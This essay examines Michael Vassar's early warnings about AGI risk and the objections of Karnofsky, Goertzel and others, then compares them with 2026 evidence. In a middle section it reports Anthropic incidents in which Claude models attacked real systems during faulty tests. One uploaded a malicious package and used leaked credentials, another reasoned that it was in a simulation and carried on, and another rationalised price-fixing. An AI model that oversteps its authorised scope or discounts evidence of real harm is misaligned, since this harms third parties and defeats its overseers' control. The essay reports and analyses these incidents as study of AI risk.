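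Karnofsky admitted that he had no tight argument for the 90 percent, but the figure isn't absurd. If ten separate things have to go right and each has an 80 percent chance, the chance that all ten do is 11 percent. His underlying point was that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them along the way, and the Institute proposed to risk the world on a theory it could never test beforehand.

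This is a serious objection to Vassar's remedy, but it hardly weakens his warning. If even an elaborate attempt to specify good goals would probably fail, a careless attempt would be worse.

Karnofsky's other main objection, which does bear on the warning, was that people should expect AGI to be a tool rather than an agent. Both work out the best action, but an agent carries it out and a tool displays it. Google Maps, for example, is a tool that scores possible routes and shows the best one, and nothing would lead it to trick a driver into taking that route. Karnofsky thought people should expect the same of AGI because nearly all software worked this way. Such a tool could also help researchers study safety before anyone built an agent.

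Muehlhauser conceded that the Institute's clear published arguments had not dealt with the idea. Vassar's case depends on a system that acts, so a world of tools would have been much safer than the one he described. But tools tend to become agents, because once a program gives reliable answers, letting it act on them saves work. By 2026, AI companies were running models that worked for many hours, taking one action after another without a person involved between steps.

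### Goertzel's "Scary Idea"

In October 2010, Ben Goertzel, who was trying to build AGI himself, published an essay on what he called the Singularity Institute's Scary Idea, the belief that anyone who built advanced AGI without a design proved to be safe would very probably end the human race. The Institute had helped fund his OpenCog project in 2008 and had given him the title of director of research. The relationship cooled when Vassar took over as leader, though Goertzel wrote that he had enjoyed working with Vassar on the board of Humanity+, a transhumanist organization.

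Goertzel complained that he had never found a clear argument for it, so he assembled one from four claims:

1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to people.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so a machine with roughly human values could soon lose its respect for them.
3. Once AGI reaches a certain level, it is fairly likely to improve itself explosively, and people will have little hope of stopping it.
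4. Unless the AI was provably Friendly from the beginning, such an explosion will very probably produce a machine that doesn't respect people's right to exist.

He accepted that the conclusion followed from these premises. He found the first reasonably plausible but was much more doubtful about the others. He thought human values were fairly robust because they had changed over the centuries and took many forms. He thought an explosive takeoff was possible, but only after an AI had obviously reached the level of a highly intelligent person, and he expected progress to that level to be gradual. He had no strong sense of the odds that such a takeoff would end well.

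His defense of human values isn't convincing. People have changed their values many times, but they were still around to choose the next ones, and a machine that acted on a poor copy of their values might not leave them that chance. He was more convincing about the first premise. Developers choose how to build a system and throw away versions that behave badly, rather than picking minds at random, so it is more useful to ask how far their mistakes can take a system from what they intended.

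Goertzel also doubted that a proof of safety was possible. It would depend on current physics, which might be wrong, and on a precise definition of "friendly", which nobody had. He suspected that any practical AGI would be partly unpredictable. These objections count against the Institute's more demanding proposals, but Vassar did not ask for a proof in the podcast excerpt. Vassar's suggestion that a machine would have to learn human values from humans is fairly close to Goertzel's view that an AI would learn them best through real contact with people.

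Goertzel proposed building early systems such as artificial toddlers and robot maids, studying their behavior, and deciding what to do next once there was a tested theory. He thought avoiding AGI development would be extremely bad, because AGI could cure diseases and many people were dying every day. He had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but his plan would supply the feedback Karnofsky found missing. AI companies later did something similar, and by 2026 there were results to examine.

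### Goals that nobody wrote down

The weakest part of Vassar's argument is the premise that a machine's makers specify everything about it. Today's developers choose the training material and the scoring, but they don't write goals into a model. They start with billions of random numbers and adjust them until the model predicts text well, then adjust them further to make high-scoring answers and actions more likely. They find out afterwards how the model behaves.

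Anthropic gave a detailed example in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). In four incidents, Claude models had to find a hidden piece of data on a practice network. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but someone had set up the tests wrongly, and the models attacked real systems. Claude Mythos 5 registered an account on PyPI, the public store from which most Python software is installed, and uploaded a malicious package. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a password or key leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database.

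Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. Anthropic's researchers reran the episode from various points with stronger signs that the internet was real. The model became more willing to acknowledge possible harm, but it carried on much as before and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. The researchers searched the model's training for the source of this biased reasoning and found no single root cause.

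This seriously weakens Vassar's remedy. He assumed that makers could choose a machine's preferences just by deciding to, but here the makers could not even explain an important preference afterwards. They did have some influence through training, though much less than a designer would have. Adding training tasks that teach a model to respect boundaries reduced biased reasoning, and on a scale from 1 to 10, where 1 is best, the average score fell from about 4 for Mythos 5 to 1.6 for the later Mythos 5.1.

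The results also show that learning what people value is different from wanting it, two things Vassar conflated. Claude Fable 5 described price-fixing as unethical and then talked itself into fixing prices in a business exercise. A machine could study human brains, understand human values thoroughly and still not act on them.

The host's worry that an AI's goals could drift looks more plausible than it did in 2009. Vassar imagined a machine that approves its own changes, but training changes a model from outside, regardless of its current goals. Anthropic trained one version of Claude Opus 4.8 to be more willing to cheat on its tasks. In a simulated test, this version attacked an outside company in 38 percent of runs, while the eight ordinary models tested for comparison never did. Training also involves randomness, which Vassar had named as an exception, so his argument for stable goals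 did not cover models trained this way.

These failures support his warning more than his remedy. As in the ice cream example, the models did damage while pursuing the task they had been given. Anthropic found no sign that they had any goal beyond the task or tried to hide anything. Such actions were not confined to tests with a faulty setup. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers tests by the British government's AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the exercise and affected real people and organizations.

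But the models also did things a single-minded maximizer would not. One broke off its attack when it realized the target was real, although it usually continued when researchers reran the episode. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked much less often after researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious as the four. Training on human writing and judgments seems to give models a rough, unreliable version of human standards, which is far from the random goal in Goertzel's first premise. This makes "all but certain" hard to defend, but there is still a real danger that makers will get the goals wrong without knowing it.

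The incidents are also evidence against rejecting constraint altogether. Anthropic believes none of the four would have happened if the tests had been properly cut off from the internet. Vassar was talking about a godlike AI, and ordinary barriers can still stop far weaker systems.

How long that will last is uncertain. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that undetected severe and pervasive misalignment, meaning harmful aims across most of a model's behavior, was very unlikely. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that case for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review, but it removed nothing. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They called the report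 "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Vassar's argument was about an AI with "sufficient power", so a risk that is low because models have limited ability is not evidence against it.

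## Why did he think the danger was neglected, and how did he rank it?

In 2009, few people who built AI systems considered whether one might someday endanger humanity. Myers quoted Ariel Rabkin, a Berkeley doctoral student in computer science, in her Forbes article on that year's Singularity Summit. Rabkin said that nobody he worked with had ever mentioned the Singularity, and he considered human-level AI "really hard" and far off.

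The subject did have an audience. More than 800 people attended that Summit, and a weekend ticket cost $498. In July, the New York Times had reported that a group of computer scientists was debating limits on research that might lead people to lose control of machines. A thread about the article on the discussion site MetaFilter, *How would it be, for example, to relate to a machine* (2009), includes the objection that nothing suggests a rule-based process can "wake up". Vassar's argument didn't require machines to be conscious, since the ice cream machine in his example could seize every dairy farm on Earth without consciousness.

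The Institute caused some of the neglect itself. In June 2011 it lost money on a summit in Salt Lake City because too few people came. Cannon (2011), in *Singularity Institute Summit in Salt Lake City*, blamed the low turnout partly on poor publicity. He was well connected among the local transhumanists but heard about the event only a few days beforehand.

Vassar looked for deeper causes, in how scientists decide what to believe and in how institutions react to surprises.

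### The red button

In his 2010 Singularity Summit talk, "The Darwinian Method", Vassar contrasted experimental science, which produces new evidence by trying things out, with scholarship, which has to make sense of existing evidence.

He had given an earlier version, *What is Science?* (Vassar, 2010), at Google that July. In it, he contrasted the analytic method of the Enlightenment with the synthetic method of Romanticism and classical scholarship. He thought people should use both, but that their practitioners had been in conflict since Rousseau and Marx, with disastrous results. His case study was Darwin, a natural choice because he couldn't rerun the history of life and had to fit together what breeders, geologists and naturalists had already observed.

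If pressing a red button might kill everyone, people can't learn whether it is deadly by experiment, because nobody would survive to learn that it was. They have to decide whether to press it on the strength of argument alone, and the argument will be uncertain. A scientist who refuses to believe anything without an experiment cannot take the danger seriously in time.

Bostrom had made a similar point in *Existential Risks* in 2002. He argued that people learned to cope with fires, epidemics and wars by trial and error, but have evolved no biological or cultural mechanisms for a disaster that can happen only once.

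Applying the button to AI is a straightforward inference from Vassar's other statements. He told the skeptics' podcast that nobody could constrain a superintelligence. If so, anyone who built one to find out whether it was dangerous would be pressing the button.

Before the first atomic test in 1945, scientists at Los Alamos had to work out on paper whether the explosion could set fire to the atmosphere. They correctly concluded that it couldn't, but they had a well-tested theory of nuclear reactions to calculate with. Even with that theory, physicists still made mistakes. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) recounts that the designers of the Castle Bravo bomb, tested in 1954, expected a blast of 6 megatons and got 15. The fallout killed people and exposed more than a thousand to serious radiation. Nobody has a theory of machine minds as good as the physics behind either calculation.

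Unlike pressing a button, developing AI isn't all or nothing. Researchers can test weaker systems and learn something about stronger ones, although a test of a weak system can't show what it would do if it had the power to escape control. The button analogy also fits badly with how sure Vassar later became. In 2015 he told Big Think that it was "basically analytically compulsory" to expect AI to replace humanity by default, which is surprising if only uncertain arguments are available. His warning didn't need so much confidence, because a 10 percent chance of killing everyone is reason enough not to press a button.

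### Why a warning might not get through

People hear about too many supposed catastrophic dangers to investigate them all. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson filtered them with a simple rule: he was skeptical of predictions about specific future technologies, especially those a science fiction writer would come up with. *Missing the boat* gives this as one reason he declined an invitation to join the Lifeboat Foundation's scientific advisory board.

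This rule is sensible for someone with limited time, since most such predictions fail. But it rejects a forecast because of what it resembles, without examining the reasoning behind it. If a real danger looked like science fiction, careful people using the rule would miss it along with everyone else.

Vassar expected this to happen with nanotechnology. His long paper *Corporate Cornucopia* (2006) discusses how a company might develop nanofactories, machines that would assemble products atom by atom, and sell what they made. He thought nanofactories would be invented much as the airplane was, with many small groups working on something most people still considered impossible, even as it became easier every year. He predicted that most investors still wouldn't know about the breakthrough weeks after its announcement. There might have been so many false claims by then that markets would ignore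 the true one.

He also suggested that widespread belief in radical change could cause enough economic and political havoc to prevent the change. If so, most people in a normally functioning society don't believe such forecasts, whether or not they are true.

AI did not follow this pattern for long. Investors noticed within months when language models became useful, and put enormous sums into them. They took the models' abilities seriously much sooner than the dangers, a gap that isn't anticipated in the 2006 paper.

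Vassar expected hostility as well as disbelief. In the paper he called hostility a nearly certain early result of any massive technological disruption, even one that improved people's lives, though he thought treatments to reverse aging might be an exception. He discussed public resistance again in his October 2009 interview with Cobb. In December 2010 he spoke at Breakthrough Philanthropy, an evening in San Francisco for groups seeking support for ambitious technology. According to its description, the talk would correct "the biases that run wild in standard futurism and philanthropy" (Vassar, 2010).

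His distrust of institutions began with the National Nanotechnology Initiative, a large American research program. According to his Lifeboat Foundation biography, he began trying to understand society after someone had "stolen" the program, and he then studied economics and later business. The biography doesn't name the culprit, but enthusiasts for molecular manufacturing commonly complained that the program had spent its money on ordinary chemistry and materials science.

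Vassar sometimes wanted less attention, not more. In 2006 he advised the inventors of nanofactories to keep quiet, or at least to play down what the machines could do, because publicity would attract competitors and armies. Three years later he was running an organization that publicized AI at a yearly conference, although the same worry about publicity applied to AI. Shane Legg, whose work Vassar had praised to supporters, went on to co-found DeepMind, one of the leading companies trying to build AGI.

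### Could anyone slow down?

At the South by Southwest panel in 2011, Vassar said the way to reduce the risk would be to slow down. But according to Hertling's notes, he added that the free market, collective human will and governments had never managed a deliberate slowdown. He also thought people had only until about 2030 to influence events, which left little time to build better institutions.

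"Never" is too strong. In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked biologists everywhere to put off certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and as far as anyone knows, they did. The following February, about 140 people met at the Asilomar conference center in California and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules, with the strictest precautions for the riskiest experiments.

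That was a deliberate, collective slowdown, but an easy one, because it lasted less than a year, few laboratories could do the experiments, and hardly anyone stood to lose money. Computer scientists discussed limits on AI at the same conference center in 2009 but didn't call for a pause.

Governments have a mixed record of limiting dangerous weapons. Anger over the fallout from Castle Bravo helped bring about the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, but this took nine years, and the nuclear powers went on developing weapons by testing them underground. Washington and Moscow later made large cuts to their arsenals, and the world's stock of warheads fell from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to fewer than 13,000. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention outlawed a whole class of weapon, but the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran an enormous biological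 weapons program.

Vassar could have made a narrower claim, limited to technologies that are commercially valuable, militarily important and easy to copy. *Corporate Cornucopia* lists these three features among the things that make nanotechnology hard to control. Nuclear warheads have no commercial market and are difficult to make, and the DNA experiments of 1974 had little immediate value to companies or armies. It is much harder to find a technology with all three features that any institution has held back for long.

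AI has all three. In 2023, more than 30,000 people signed an open letter asking companies to stop training more powerful models for at least six months, but the companies carried on. Lawmakers drafted bills to restrict the strongest systems. *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, describes how people then began to use AI for work, school and children's birthday parties, and stopped talking about the end of the world.

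In September 2025, California's governor signed SB 53, which requires large developers of the most powerful AI models to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The law doesn't limit how fast they may make their models more capable. Vassar's pessimism was better justified for AI than it had been for genetic engineering.

### From nanotechnology to AI

In the extract that Greater Kashmir published, Barrat makes Vassar's turn to AI after meeting Yudkowsky in 2003 sound more sudden than it was. *Corporate Cornucopia* appeared three years after the meeting, and the Lifeboat Foundation describes Vassar as turning gradually to nanotechnology in light of theories about general AI. He kept working on nanotechnology but increasingly judged it by how it would affect AI.

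The 2006 paper sorts the risks of nanotechnology into three classes. The first is economic disruption. Vassar estimated that nanofactories would make 10 to 20 percent of American jobs obsolete within a year and, without advanced AI, 60 to 80 percent of current work unnecessary within a decade. He thought society could survive this with help for the unemployed. The second is deliberate abuse, from self-replicating robots to universal surveillance, which he considered manageable as long as a few trustworthy people kept tight control of the technology.

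He already ranked the remaining class, AI, first, calling it "final and most critical", although the paper was meant to be about another subject. Nanofactories would produce vast computing power and reveal a great deal about the brain, making AI easier to build than to control. The result could be human extinction.

Vassar argued that building AI safely takes about the same intelligence however powerful computers are, while building it unsafely takes less as computers improve. If researchers' ability were rated from 0 to 100, a safe design might always require a 95. An unsafe one might require a 90 on slow computers but only a 60 on fast ones, where a mediocre researcher can try millions of designs and keep whatever works. Faster computers would then let many more people build unsafe AI without helping anyone build safe AI.

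The second half of this has held up well, since developers have relied heavily on more computing power and often can't explain what their models learned. The first half is more doubtful, because safety tests also use computing power, and researchers can use AI models to help them look for faults in other models.

He therefore wanted people to become more intelligent and computing power to stay scarce. He wanted research to focus on improving human minds rather than machines, and he thought longer lives would help by giving each person more time to think about a problem. He thought a company with nanofactories should keep computing power scarce by selling computers just good enough to drive its competitors out of the market and holding back the much better ones it could make.

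This plan put a private monopoly in charge of a deliberate slowdown. It would work only if the company had a lead of several years and chose to give up an enormous profit. Vassar also saw that some of the company's thousands of researchers might try to evolve an AI on its machines, and he called restrictions on those machines a stopgap.

He expected commercial nanotechnology to arrive more slowly than its value would suggest, because whoever invented it would struggle to keep the proceeds. *Corporate Cornucopia* assumed, for the sake of argument, that someone would succeed within twenty years, but that period ended in May 2026 without a nanofactory. The paper ranks AI as the greatest danger because AI threatened a complete loss of control, while good management could contain the other dangers. It doesn't base that ranking on AI arriving sooner or costing less than nanotechnology.

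Vassar and Robert Freitas also proposed NanoShield, which the Lifeboat Foundation describes as an "immune system" of sensors and defenses that would detect and stop harmful uses of nanotechnology. The foundation warns that the shield's owners might use it to oppress people, or that a bug or a hacker might turn it destructive. A worldwide defense that acts by itself would therefore raise some of the same problems as a powerful AI.

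The proposal, on the Lifeboat Foundation's site, opens with biological weapons and new diseases as probably the most immediate danger to life on Earth. This is compatible with ranking AI first, because the most immediate danger need not be the worst.

Freitas also found a reason to worry less about nanotechnology. One feared disaster was "ecophagy", in which tiny machines eat the living world to make copies of themselves. Lifeboat Foundation's *Launch of NanoShield Fund* (2008) reports his preliminary evidence that building diamond structures atom by atom might be too unreliable at ordinary temperatures to sustain such a disaster. If he was right, nanotechnology had one fewer possible way to cause extinction, while the risk from AI was unchanged.

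By 2013 Vassar clearly ranked AI first. In his endorsement of Barrat's *Our Final Invention*, he called AI "humanity's most critical challenge" and the book a *Silent Spring* for the new century. People exaggerate in endorsements, but this one agrees with what he had written in 2006. The comparison was also more hopeful than his remark about slowing down, since the American government banned most uses of DDT ten years after Rachel Carson warned about pesticides in *Silent Spring* (1962).

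Neglect can't have decided the ranking, because he could have stayed with nanotechnology if he had only wanted the most overlooked danger. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* (2015) found that only a few small nonprofits focused on the subject and that universities gave it little explicit attention.

### A large risk and a useful donation

A donor who accepted Vassar's whole argument would still have to ask whether giving to the Singularity Institute would help. GiveWell's post *Singularity Summit* (June 2010) addressed this question after Karnofsky had spoken with Vassar. Karnofsky believed that AI carried enormous risks and benefits and thought it a shame that many people laughed off the discussion, but he didn't consider the Institute a strong opportunity for donors.

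The two views are consistent because the value of a gift depends on how much it changes the risk:

V = N × (p₀ − p₁)

V is the number of lives the gift is expected to save, N is the number of people at risk, p₀ is the chance of disaster without the gift, and p₁ is the chance with it. A gift that leaves a 50 percent chance of disaster unchanged saves nobody, while one that lowers a 1 percent chance to 0.9 percent saves an expected 7 million out of 7 billion people. V can also be negative. One reader, Ian Turner, asked what would happen if a charity trying to prevent the end of life ended up causing it.

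Another reader, Nick Beckstead, argued that even a tiny change could be worthwhile. He noted that a single vote in some American states has about a one in 10 million chance of deciding a presidential election, yet it can still be reasonable to vote. He thought a lifetime of effective donations could lower the chance of an existential disaster by one in a billion.

For the 7 billion people then alive, that comes to seven expected lives. If an ordinary health charity could save a life for $5,000, a donor could save seven there for $35,000. Beckstead's estimate makes a strong case for reducing existential risk only if future generations also count, since extinction would prevent them from ever living.

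Karnofsky said he would pay to avert a one in a billion chance of a billion deaths if he trusted the numbers. He worried about "Pascal's mugging", a thought experiment in which a stranger demands money and promises a reward so vast that even a minute chance of it seems to justify paying. In Karnofsky's version, nobody has any real idea of the probability, and the argument rests entirely on the size of the stakes. Beckstead replied that people who can't name an exact probability can often still be confident that it exceeds some low threshold. Karnofsky answered that he couldn't comfortably put the Institute's chance of success above any threshold.

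He also complained that the usual arguments for working on existential risk would sound equally good almost whatever the facts were, including facts about the particular plan and the people carrying it out. The complaint applies to much of what Vassar said in public. His claims about goals and human irrationality, if true, show that a danger exists, but not that seven people with half a million dollars could reduce it. The philosopher Peter Singer had the same difficulty in *Peter Singer interview*. He could see how to search for asteroids and perhaps deflect one, but found it very hard to see what anyone could do about a takeover by AI.

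Vassar had an answer of sorts in the program he announced in 2009. If hardly anyone was working on a problem, a few papers, a forecasting tool and a conference might achieve more than they would in a crowded field. Neglect makes early work cheaper, but it can also mean that nobody knows what to do, and a donor needs some way to tell whether that is the case. Karnofsky preferred projects with visible results in the short or medium term, because it would be clear if they failed. In January 2012, the month Vassar formally left the Institute, Karnofsky wrote that he still stood by the post. The Institute had at first given him the impression that it couldn't use more money. Its representatives later told him that it could, but showed no interest in explaining how.
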